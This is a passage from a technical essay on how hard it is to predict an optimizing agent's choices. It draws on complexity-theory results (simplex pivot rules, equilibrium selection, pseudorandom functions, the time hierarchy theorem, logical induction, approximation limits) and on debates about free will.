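An agent can be easy to predict even if it takes exponentially many steps. Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014), in *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, studied the problem of deciding whether a given corner lies on a pivot rule's path. They invented an artificial rule for which this problem is PSPACE-complete, and conjectured that the same is true of Dantzig's rule and most other known rules. But they showed that the problem is easy for the classical shadow-vertex rule.

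This rule starts with an easy problem, for which the starting corner is the best solution, and gradually turns it into the real one. If the easy problem has values c₀ and limits b₀, and the real one has values c and limits b, the agent solves the problem with

values (1 − λ)c₀ + λc and limits (1 − λ)b₀ + λb

as λ rises from 0 to 1. A corner is on the path exactly when it is the best solution for some λ in that range. Each condition for being the best puts an upper or lower limit on λ, and a predictor only has to check that the limits are compatible.

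For the sack of fractional items, suppose the easy problem gives every item a value of −10, so that the best pack is empty, and leaves the capacity at 10. In the blended problem, A is worth 40λ − 10 and B is worth 34λ − 10. The pack with only A is on the path because it is the best pack when λ is between 0.25 and about 0.29. The pack with only B is not on the path, since λ would have to be at least 0.29 for B to be worth packing and at most 0.25 for A not to be. The predictor can check these conditions on λ without following the path, and the same test works on paths with exponentially many corners.

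Adler and colleagues connect this with the history of the simplex method. In the early 1980s, researchers struggled to work out its average running time because they couldn't tell which corners would be on the path. They made progress once Borgwardt and Smale turned to the shadow-vertex rule. Disser and colleagues report that variants of this rule run in polynomial time on average, and on worst-case problems after small random changes to the data. No known pivot rule takes polynomial time on every linear program. The simplex method is fast in practice, though, so a predictor facing ordinary problems can usually just run it.

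### Which equilibrium will the players reach?

Games can also have several acceptable answers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives the example of two hunters who each choose between a stag and a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 8. A player who hunts a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. There are three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. A predictor who knows only that the players will reach an equilibrium can't tell which one it will be.

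Finding any equilibrium of a game is complete for PPAD, a class that lies between P and NP. PPAD's defining problem uses a network of 2^n points. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, and two small circuits give the next and previous points. One point is known to be the start of a line, and the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. Suppose there are eight points and two lines, 0→5→2→6 and 3→7→1→4. Given the starting point 0, the correct answers are 3, 4 and 6.

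The line that starts at 0 ends at 6, and finding that particular end is PSPACE-complete. Checking 4's neighbours confirms that it is an end, but doesn't show which line it belongs to. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, used this difference to study the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a method for two-player games that resembles the simplex method. The algorithm can begin in several ways, which may lead to different equilibria. They proved that computing any of the equilibria it can reach is PSPACE-complete.

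They proved the same for a theory that economists designed to predict players. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players start from prior beliefs about each other and gradually replace them with what the others actually do. At time t they play the game

G_t = (1 − t)G₀ + tG

where G is the real game and G₀ is a game in which each player responds only to the prior beliefs. For almost all games, following the equilibrium from t = 0 to t = 1 leads to a single equilibrium of G. If each hunter initially thinks the other is as likely as not to hunt the stag, hunting it is worth 4 on average, so both start with the stag and stay with it. If the initial probability is 1/10, hunting the stag is worth only 0.8, and they end up with hares.

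The blending doesn't give the predictor the same shortcut as the shadow-vertex rule, although the two look alike. In the shadow-vertex rule, λ only rises, and each λ has one best corner (barring ties). A blended game can have many equilibria at the same t, so a predictor may have to follow the path to see which one the players have reached. Goldberg and colleagues showed that t may have to reverse direction exponentially many times along it. The theory selects one equilibrium, but in the worst case neither the players nor an economist could compute it in reasonable time.

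### An agent with a secret key

So far, the agents that were hard to predict took a long time to act. A fast agent can also be hard to predict if the predictor doesn't know its whole program. Suppose that each day an agent gets a numbered sack and two identical items, and the sack has room for only one, so either choice is optimal. The agent feeds the sack's number and a secret key into a function that returns 0 or 1, and takes the left item for 0 and the right for 1.

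Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) showed how to build a suitable function in *How to Construct Random Functions*. They start with a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast procedure can tell from random. Using a generator that doubles the length of its input, the agent applies it to the key and keeps the left half of the output if the first binary digit of the sack's number is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the next digit to choose a half again, and repeats this for each remaining digit. The first bit of the last half it keeps determines which item it takes. If sack numbers have 60 binary digits, each choice takes 60 calls to the generator, and the key fixes the agent's choices for 2^60 sacks.

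No polynomial-time predictor without the key can do noticeably better than chance on a new sack, even after seeing the agent's choices on many sacks that the predictor picked. Such a predictor could be used to tell the function from a truly random one, because anyone predicting truly random choices between two items is right half the time. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that telling the two apart is as hard as telling the generator's output from random strings. The result therefore assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which is, as far as anyone knows, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

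A predictor with the key can predict every choice with no more computation than the agent uses to make it. A predictor without the key could test every possible key against the agent's past choices, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and checking a billion a second would take around 10^22 years. The key makes choices hard to predict only when the options are equally good. If one item were worth more than the other, an optimizer would have to take it, so anyone could predict the choice.

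### Learning from past choices

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that agents with much simpler rules can be just as hard to learn from a record of their behaviour. Their results cover rules that can be written as a short logical formula and rules that a finite automaton can follow. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. The learner sees the agent's choices in random situations and has to predict the agent's choices in new situations of the same kind. If a polynomial-time learner did even slightly better than guessing for every rule of either type, it could be used to break RSA encryption. This is true however the learner represents what it has learned.

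The proof relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. The agent receives an encrypted 0 or 1, decrypts it, and acts on the result. An observer can encrypt 0s and 1s itself, so it can produce as many examples of the agent's behaviour as it likes, and watching the agent gives it no further information. If the observer could learn from these examples to predict the agent's response to a new message, it could decrypt that message without the private key.

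A long enough record may leave only one rule of the given size that fits, so the obstacle is the computation needed to find it. The theorem also concerns the worst case, with the hardest rules of each type and the least helpful choice of situations. A predictor that already has a short list of candidate rules, such as the greedy rule and full optimization, can test each one against the record.

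## Can a decision be known faster than by running the agent?

A predictor that has the agent's whole program, including any secret key, can run it and wait for the answer. Sometimes reading the program is faster. An agent that counts to a billion and then packs item A takes a long time to run, but anyone who reads its program can see immediately what it will do. However, no general method can take any program and any instance and find the program's choice in fewer steps than the program itself uses. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns ruled this out in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that programs without it can't.

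### A program that contradicts its predictor

The proof supposes that a fast predictor exists, and then uses it to write a program that it gets wrong. Suppose every program answers yes or no, and each has a number, so that a program can take another program's number, or its own, as its input. A program has 1,000 steps to answer, and if it runs out of time, its answer counts as no. (In the theorem the limit grows with the length of the input, but a fixed limit is enough to show the idea.) Now suppose that a predictor P can take the number of any program, along with any input, and find the program's answer in 900 steps. Someone could then write a program G that works as follows:

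1. Take an input k, and run P to find out what program k answers when its input is its own number, k.
2. Give the opposite answer.

If everything apart from running P takes 10 steps, G always answers within 910 steps. G is itself a program, so it has its own number. When G receives that number as input, it runs P to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite one. P is therefore wrong about G, so no predictor can be this fast and also right about every program.

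A table of answers shows why mathematicians call this a diagonal proof:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Program 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| G | No | Yes | No |

G reverses the answers on the diagonal that starts at the top left, so its answers differ from every row on the numbered list in at least one place. If P were as fast as supposed, G would itself be on that list, and its row would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

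G contains a copy of P, which it runs to compute the prediction itself. Storing the right answer for G inside P doesn't help, because someone can write a new G that contains the updated P.

A slower predictor avoids the contradiction. If P takes 2,000 steps, G is still running P when G's 1,000 steps run out, so G's answer counts as no. P can correctly predict this, but only after G's deadline. The predictor must sometimes take longer than the agent, but not much longer. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that the theorem is close to tight. For example, a single program can simulate any n²-step program on inputs of length n in about n^2.0001 steps.

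### Reading the program instead of running it

Some questions about an agent concern all its choices at once, such as whether it will ever pack item A. Running the program on one sack after another may never settle this, so a predictor might analyse the code instead. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, shows that no method of analysis can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem covers any question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

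The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a procedure Q could always tell whether an agent will ever pack item A. Given any program M, we can write an agent that first runs M and then, if M stops, packs A. If M never stops, the agent never packs anything. We could therefore use Q to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so Q cannot exist.

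The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour. If the agent runs M and then finds the best pack, it is an optimizer exactly when M stops. So no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is an optimizer.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular program. A programmer can easily prove what the greedy agent does with every sack. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps on a given sack, because a predictor can answer those by running the program for that many steps.

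### Does this explain the sense of freedom?

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) applies these results to people. He calls something a "decider" if it takes in the information it needs for a decision, processes it and produces the decision. He assumes that computers can in principle simulate the laws of physics, so his results cover a person choosing lunch or a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. Turing's argument shows that no general technique can tell whether a decider will reach a decision at all. If deciders have a time limit, the argument of Hartmanis and Stearns shows that any general technique for predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does. A decider that answers questions about its own decisions must also sometimes take longer to answer than to decide.

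Lloyd concludes that deciders can't in general know what they will decide without in effect simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. In his view, this is why people feel free, even if physics determines everything they do. He thinks a smartphone's operating system could also feel free, because it can simulate other programs and has to manage its own use of memory. A thermostat couldn't, because it has only two internal states and can't model itself.

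This conclusion is stronger than the theorem. Every fast general predictor gets some program wrong, but the proof constructs that program using the predictor itself. A fast method could still correctly predict almost every decision people make. Lloyd also claims that predicting people takes at least as much computation "on average" as they use themselves, but a proof about some programs doesn't establish an average.

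His own example of free choice suggests that predicting a person can be cheap. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew every time what he would order. Lloyd tells the story to show that a choice can be hidden from the person making it and obvious to someone else. But he had seen all the same lunches, so the theorem can't explain why he didn't know what he would order. (Whether he could have used that record while still making up his mind is a separate dispute in philosophy.)

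The theorem yields particular machines for which no shortcut always works. As Lloyd reports, Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a program with about T² steps can take the number of any T-step program and output the opposite of what that program answers when given its own number. If an agent runs this one program, no predictor limited to T steps can be right about it on every input. Showing that a person or a chess computer is also hard to predict would take a separate proof about that person or computer. The results about the simplex method are proofs of this kind, although they assume that P and PSPACE differ.

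### A second party with a faster computer

Aaronson, a computer scientist, objects that despite these theorems, one agent, Alice, can predict another, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power. The theorems limit how far the number of steps can be reduced, but a faster machine finishes the same steps sooner. If Bob thinks for an hour and Alice can simulate him at 100 times his speed, she knows his decision after 36 seconds. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works, and says the brain's owner would find the result demoralizing.

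If Alice tells Bob her prediction, he may do something else. She can avoid this by sealing it in an envelope that he opens after he has acted, or by giving him an encrypted prediction and withholding the key until then. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could reliably predict Bob this way, it would probably change how Bob saw himself as much as knowing the predictions in advance would. He therefore sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether the laws of physics would let Alice learn enough about Bob's brain without destroying it. He considers this an open scientific question.

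Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, also doubt that speed matters to free will. In their example, John, a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts, sometimes makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One night, scientists scan his brain, body and apartment, and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will do. The simulation correctly predicts the omelette, but it may finish before or after John cooks it. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely can't depend on which comes first. They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the right answer.

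### Wolfram's claim that there are no shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility goes further than the time hierarchy theorem. According to Krumm and Müller, a system is computationally irreducible if predicting it requires a nearly perfect simulation of all its details. A gas planet's orbit isn't irreducible, because Kepler's laws approximate it well without tracking the planet's molecules. Wolfram thinks many other systems are computationally irreducible.

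Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells change together according to a fixed rule. Some rules have shortcuts. Suppose that at each step a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. A predictor can therefore check those two cells instead of running all 1,024 steps. For some equally simple rules, nobody has found a shortcut, but that doesn't prove none exists.

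Wolfram suggests that irreducibility explains why the human will seems free, but he only "strongly suspect[s]" that brains are irreducible. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that even if Wolfram is right, a will that appears free may not be free.

Wolfram's book doesn't define irreducibility exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed calling a function f irreducible if every efficient program that computes f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1) along the way. Krumm and Müller point out that it isn't clear how many functions meet this definition. There is a proof that some programs have no substantial shortcut, but the claims that most complex systems have none and that brains have none are still conjectures.

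Krumm and Müller conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the outputs of every program must, for most programs, use some form of step-by-step simulation, however long it takes. If this is right and John is like a typical program, any successful prediction of his breakfast would contain something that corresponds to his thoughts. They haven't been able to prove the conjecture, partly because it is hard to state exactly without making it trivial or false.

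### Predicting with less memory

A predictor that simulates every step can still use much less memory than the agent. An agent that runs for t steps may fill about t units of memory. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed in 1975 that a simulator needs only about t/log t. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced this to about √(t log t). For an agent that runs for a trillion steps, the newer result lowers the requirement from about 25 billion units to about 6 million, ignoring constant factors.

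Williams divides the agent's run into blocks of b steps. To work out what happens in one block, the simulator needs only the results of the block just before it and of the few earlier blocks in which the agent last used the parts of memory it is using now. Each of those blocks depends on a few earlier blocks in turn, so the dependencies form a tree with the last block at its root and up to about t/b levels.

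The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to follow one branch at a time and store a block's worth of results at each level. This takes about (t/b) × b = t units of memory, so it saves nothing. But in 2024 Cook and Mertz published a method that needs only a few blocks' worth of memory in total, plus a small amount for each level. For Williams's tree, the memory it uses is about

b + (t/b) log b

Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are about equal when b is √(t log t), which gives Williams's result.

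The same block can appear in many places in the tree, and the simulator saves memory by recomputing it each time instead of storing it. The method therefore doesn't reveal the agent's choice any sooner, but it shows that a step-by-step simulation never needs to hold the agent's complete state in memory.

Williams proved the result for multitape Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write on several tapes. He doesn't know how to extend it to all machines that can jump directly to any place in memory, as ordinary computers can. It does extend to such machines if the memory locations they use at each step are easy to compute in advance.

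### Probabilities for computations that haven't finished

A predictor that doesn't have time to run the agent can still assign a probability to each choice. Standard probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it requires anyone certain of some facts to be certain of everything that follows from them, including the output of a known program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities over time.

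*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in the claim "the agent packs A in sack 12" pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent. A slow process proves one claim after another, for instance by running the agent to the end. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The paper's algorithm meets this condition by adding traders to a mixture each day and setting prices at which the mixture can gain almost nothing.

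Suppose that on day n the market opens trading on sack n, and the agent takes 2^n days to choose what to pack in it. The agent always packs A, but nobody can prove this in general. If the day-n price of "the agent packs A in sack n" kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the agent to finish, collect $1 and repeat with a later sack, earning more than 10 cents each time without limit. No such trader can succeed against a logical inductor, so the day-n price must approach $1 as n grows. For late enough sacks, the inductor therefore predicts the choice with near certainty long before the agent makes it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any series of provable claims that a polynomial-time program can write out, however long the proofs are.

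If the agent's choices have no pattern that a fast procedure can detect, the inductor learns how often the agent makes each choice. Suppose the agent checks a different, very distant digit of π for each sack and packs A only if that digit is 7. If no fast procedure can predict these digits, the inductor's probability that the agent will pack A approaches 10 percent.

The inductor's probabilities are also well calibrated in the long run if the share of true claims at each probability settles down. Among the claims to which it gives a probability of about 80 percent, for example, the share that are true then approaches about 80 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where the share never settles. The claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single distant digit of π determines whether all the claims in a group are true or all are false. A reasoner that can't predict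 these digits should give each claim a probability of 50 percent. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones together, so the claims so far will often be mostly true or mostly false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to roughly the stated probability.

A logical inductor needs a lot of computation to make predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and is impractical, and they don't specify its running time. It can give its probabilities before the agent finishes only if the agent is slow enough, as in the example where each choice takes 2^n days. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, and its probabilities may take a very long time to become any good.

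There isn't even a general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a procedure could give, for every provable claim and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a deadline after which the claim's price would always be above that level. Anyone could then find out whether a claim is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses any of its deadlines. If the claim is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles below $1 and so eventually misses a deadline. But no procedure can decide for every claim whether it is provable, so no procedure can give these deadlines.

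## What can be foreseen without solving the agent's problem?

A predictor that lacks the computing power to run the agent can try to get most of the choice right, or predict only how well the agent will do. For the four-item sack, the predictor might be right about two items out of four, or know that the best pack is worth between 46 and 49. Predicting how well the agent will do often takes little computation, but guaranteeing that even half of the choice is right can be as hard as finding all of it.

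### Half of the bits

We can write a choice of n yes-or-no decisions as a string of n bits, so that 0110 means packing B and C. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ. A predictor that tosses a coin for each bit gets roughly half of them wrong. For any string, either that string or the one with every bit flipped is at least half right, but the predictor may not know which.

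Sheldon and Young (2018), in *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses*, ask how close a fast procedure can be guaranteed to get to a solution. One of their examples is reconstructing the inside of an object from x-ray images. A reconstruction can match the images almost perfectly and still have the wrong structure, so anyone who wants to know the structure should judge a reconstruction by how many points inside the object it gets wrong.

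What can be foreseen depends on the verifier, the procedure that checks whether a string is a solution. The same problem can have many verifiers, because a solution can be written in many ways. The natural verifier for satisfiability expects a string with one bit for each variable. Another might require the solution in an error-correcting code, which spreads the information over extra bits so that a reader can recover the whole solution from a badly damaged copy. Earlier researchers used such codes to show that, for some verifiers, getting slightly more than half the bits right is as hard as finding a solution.

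Sheldon and Young proved a limit for every NP-complete problem with a technical property that all the known natural ones have. Unless P equals NP, each of these problems has some verifier for which no polynomial-time procedure can always get half the bits right, or even slightly less than half.

The proof uses the supposed procedure to eliminate candidates. Suppose solutions have four bits, and the procedure outputs 0110 with a guarantee that some solution agrees with it in at least two places. The five strings that differ from 0110 in three or four places can be discarded, because if there is a solution, at least one is among the other 11. The next step is to number those 11 strings and write a new verifier that accepts a number if its string is a solution. Running the procedure on the new verifier eliminates more candidates. With long strings, each round removes only a small fraction, but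 after polynomially many rounds few enough remain to check one by one. The argument needs a problem whose instances can include any verifier, so Sheldon and Young prove the result for an artificial problem of this kind and then translate it to the others.

Prediction is often easier for natural verifiers. Suppose an agent has to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of a building's corridors so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end (the vertex cover problem). A predictor that knows how many guards the agent will use can predict "no guards anywhere" if the number is at most half the number of junctions, and "guards everywhere" otherwise. It will be right about at least half the junctions without knowing where any of the guards go.

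Sheldon and Young give a more informative method that works without knowing the number of guards. It solves a linear program that allows a fraction of a guard at each junction and requires the fractions at the two ends of every corridor to add up to at least 1. George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter had shown that the best fractions at a corner of this program are all 0, ½ or 1, and that some best posting has a guard at every junction marked 1 and none at those marked 0. The method predicts a guard wherever the fraction is above 0.

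Suppose a building has a hub with corridors to three dead ends, and a separate loop of three junctions. The linear program gives the hub 1, the dead ends 0, and each junction in the loop ½, so the method predicts guards at the hub and at all three junctions in the loop. A best posting has guards at the hub and any two junctions in the loop, so the prediction is wrong about one junction out of seven. In general it is wrong about at most half, though it may be closer to some other best posting than to the one the agent chooses.

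For vertex cover and several similar problems, no fast procedure can guarantee getting much more than half of a solution right, unless P equals NP. The same limit holds for satisfiability, where the proof is simple. Given a formula with 10 variables, we can add 100 copies of the first variable, each required to equal it. If a fast procedure could always get at least 66 of the 110 variables right, at least 56 of those would be copies, because only 10 are originals. The majority value among the copies would then be a correct value for the first variable. Fixing that variable and doing the same for the others would solve the whole formula. With more copies, the same argument rules out even smaller advantages over half.

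These formulas are unusual because a single decision accounts for most of the bits, so the theorem doesn't mean that a predictor of ordinary choices can do no better than getting half the bits right. For satisfiability with three variables per clause, Sheldon and Young leave open whether a fast procedure can guarantee even half.

Letting the predictor choose which bit to predict doesn't help with satisfiability either. If it could always name one variable and a value that the variable has in some solution, fixing that variable and repeating the process would produce a complete solution. For the guard problem, however, the linear program sometimes determines whether a particular junction gets a guard, as it did for the hub.

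### Close in value, far apart in content

As the greedy pack showed, a pack can be worth nearly as much as the best one without resembling it. Researchers call a procedure a value approximation if its solution is always worth nearly as much as the best one, and a structure approximation if its solution always resembles a best one. For an instance x, write A(x) for the procedure's solution and opt(x) for the best value. When the agent is maximizing, the two conditions are

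opt(x) / val(A(x)) ≤ h and d(A(x), y) ≤ h for some best solution y

where d is a distance such as Hamming distance, and h is a limit that can depend on the size of x. The greedy pack has a value ratio of about 1.02, which is nearly perfect, and a Hamming distance of 4, which is the worst possible.

van Rooij, Hamilton and colleagues (2007), in *Approximating Solution Structure*, showed that neither kind of approximation guarantees the other. A prediction of B, C and D is wrong about only one item, but that pack weighs 14 and doesn't fit in the sack.

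In the knapsack problem, the value of a best pack is easier to approximate than its contents. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim showed in 1975 that a fast procedure can come within any fixed percentage of the best value, by rounding the items' values coarsely enough that a small table covers all the possible totals. But van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, give an argument that rules out a fast way to predict the contents with at most a fixed number of errors. Suppose a fast predictor were never wrong about more than three items out of 60. Only 36,051 packs differ from its prediction in three places or fewer, so a computer could quickly go through them all, discard those that are too heavy, and keep the most valuable, which would be a best pack. If P and NP differ, no fast procedure can always find a best pack, so every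 fast predictor must sometimes make more than three errors. The same argument works for any other fixed number.

Using several predictors doesn't avoid this. If one of five fast predictors always named a best pack, someone could find a best pack quickly by running all five and keeping the most valuable pack that fits. So on some sacks, all five are wrong.

This matters for psychology because many theories describe people as approximate optimizers. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argue that people can behave as if they made optimal calculations without actually making them. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that such a theory must specify whether people come close to the optimum in value, in structure, or in how often they find it exactly, and then show that a fast procedure could come that close.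 No fast procedure can do so for some problems, such as finding the most probable explanation of some evidence in a network of causes and effects. In the worst case, finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, or that resembles it, is no easier than finding the best one.

A theory that combines an optimal goal with a heuristic method can also make conflicting predictions. If someone claims that people use the greedy rule to maximize the value of their pack, the goal predicts B and C, but the rule predicts A and D. Van Rooij and colleagues think the theory should instead describe the situations people normally face and show that the problem is tractable there. They compare this to a bird that can fly in ordinary winds but not in every storm. If they are right, the restriction also helps the predictor, because a method fast enough for a person in those situations is fast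 enough for anyone else who knows it.

### Labels that are slightly better than chance

In the Max-Cut problem, an agent splits the nodes of a network into two groups to maximize the total weight of the links between them. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast procedure that uses random steps and achieves, on average, at least about 87.8% of the best possible total. No one has found a fast procedure with a better guarantee that holds for every network.

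In *Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2024) ask whether weak hints about the best split would help. Each node comes with a label predicting its group in one fixed best split. Each label is right with probability ½ + ε, and any two labels are right or wrong independently of each other.

Copying the labels works badly. If ε is 0.1, each label is right 60 percent of the time. When a link crosses the best split, the labels separate its two ends if both labels are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If every link crosses the best split, copying the labels achieves 52 percent of the best total on average, much less than the Goemans-Williamson procedure achieves without the labels.

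The labels become useful when a node has many neighbours. Suppose a node has 6,000 neighbours in the first group and 4,000 in the second. On average, the labels put 5,200 in the first group and 4,800 in the second, a difference of 400. Dividing by 2ε, or 0.2, gives the true difference of 2,000. If the errors are fully independent, the estimate will typically be off by about 500. A linear program then searches for a split that fits these estimates.

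A node needs roughly 1/ε² neighbours for this to work. If most of the weight is on nodes with fewer, Cohen-Addad and colleagues use another method, which beats 0.878 by about 1/d² when no node has more than d neighbours. With d around 1/ε², the improvement is on the order of ε⁴. They guarantee this much for every network, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, ε⁴ is only 0.0001.

Fewer labels help much more if they are all correct. If each node has a correct label with probability ε and otherwise none, the guarantee is about

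0.858 + 0.142 × (2ε − ε²)

With labels for a tenth of the nodes, this is about 0.885.

Whether anyone could produce the noisy labels efficiently depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each node of a network must get one of k colours, and every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture is that, for any small positive number δ, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some colouring obeys at least 1 − δ of the rules from games where no colouring obeys more than δ of them. Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 0.878 of the largest possible cut in Max-Cut.

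A fast procedure that produced such labels for every network could be used to beat 0.878. So if the conjecture is true and NP-hard problems have no fast randomized solution, no such procedure exists, even for labels that are right only 51 percent of the time. Labels that are half right are easy to produce, because any labelling is at least half right about either the split or the same split with its two groups swapped. The inference doesn't apply to labels whose errors are related, as a real predictor's errors often would be. It also doesn't rule out a fast source of labels for the networks that come up in practice.

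### Totals and limits

The length of an optimizer's tour can be easy to predict even when the tour itself is not. In 1959 Jillian Beardwood, John Halton and John Hammersley proved that when n is large, the shortest tour through n random points in a square with sides of length 1 has a length close to a constant times √n. Later computer experiments put the constant at about 0.7124. A predictor can therefore say that the shortest tour through a million random points will be about 712 long, without knowing where the points are.

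The formula grows with √n because the tour has n steps and the typical distance between neighbouring points shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The total is predictable because the best tour of a large square is about as long as separate short tours of its many small regions joined together, and regions with longer tours tend to balance those with shorter ones. The predictor can estimate the length this way without learning the order in which the tour visits the points.

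The prediction depends on the points being random. If all million points are on one straight line across the square, the best tour goes along the line and back, and its length is at most about 2.8. Researchers also had to compute good tours for many random sets of points to estimate the constant, but they can reuse that estimate for any number of new predictions.

Linear programming gives limits that hold for every instance. If items could be split, the best pack for the four-item sack, called the best fractional pack, would be worth 49.2, so no pack of whole items can be worth more. A short calculation confirms this by charging 4.8 for each unit of weight. A is worth 1.2 more than its charge of 28.8, and no other item is worth more than its charge. A pack that fits has a total charge of at most 48, so its value is at most 48 + 1.2 = 49.2. Any other charge would also give a valid upper limit,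 though perhaps a weaker one. The duality theorem of linear programming shows that the lowest such limit always equals the value of the best fractional pack.

Any pack that fits gives a lower limit. The greedy rule finds one worth 46, so an optimizer must get at least 46. It can get at most 49, because the upper limit is 49.2 and all the values are whole numbers. The same charges also help predict which items the agent takes. D is worth 3.2 less than its charge, so a pack with D in it can't be worth more than 49.2 − 3.2 = 46. If the agent does better than the greedy rule, it must therefore leave D behind. On other sacks the two limits may be too far apart to exclude any item.

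### A winner without the moves

A predictor often knows who will win a game without knowing how. Vinge's Principle rules out predicting a much stronger player's exact moves without help, but it allows predicting the winner. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion. A weak player can't tell Kasparov's moves from a lesser grandmaster's, and would guess the same move for both in any position, but can still expect Kasparov to win.

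The belief that Kasparov is stronger has to come from somewhere, and it usually comes from earlier games. Chess ratings summarize such records in one number per player. In Arpad Elo's system, a player rated R_A who faces one rated R_B has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. This takes almost no work to compute, but it doesn't help predict individual moves, which models get right only some of the time.

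Even a process with no skilled agent can have unpredictable steps and a predictable result. Nobody can predict each of 10,000 coin tosses, but the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 percent of the time. Skilled agents differ in that they try to correct for interference. If someone turns over 1,000 of the tails, nothing brings the total back, but a strong chess player who loses a pawn looks for another way to win. So the prediction that Kasparov will win can still be right after surprises that would make a prediction of his moves useless.

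Predicting a game's result from the players' ratings works best when one player is much stronger. If both players are perfect, the ratings no longer help, and the predictor has to work out the result from the position.

### Does a good prediction take as much optimization?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether intelligence follows exact laws. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, traces its name to Richard Ngo, who in 2018 described a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. One law discussed in this debate would limit prediction. The value an optimizer produces depends on how efficient its method is and how much computation it uses. Predicting an option as good as the optimizer's produces the same value, so it takes a similar method with similar computation, a worse method with more, or a better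 method with less.

The argument has no exact formulation yet, and it applies only to predictions that someone could carry out as a choice, such as a specific tour or chess move. It therefore sets no minimum difficulty for predicting that the tour will be about 712 long or that Kasparov will win, since neither prediction specifies a tour or a move.

Easy problems are an acknowledged exception. A predictor that uses the simple winning strategy for nim can match any optimizer at the game, however much computation the optimizer uses. The exception also covers NP-hard problems that are easy to solve nearly perfectly. For example, the method of Ibarra and Kim gets within 1 percent of the best value on every knapsack in polynomial time. An agent may do an enormous search for the last 1 percent, but a predictor that only has to match the other 99 can skip it. Matching the value doesn't guarantee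 the right prediction, however. The agent with the secret key chooses between two identical items, so either prediction has the full value, but one is wrong.

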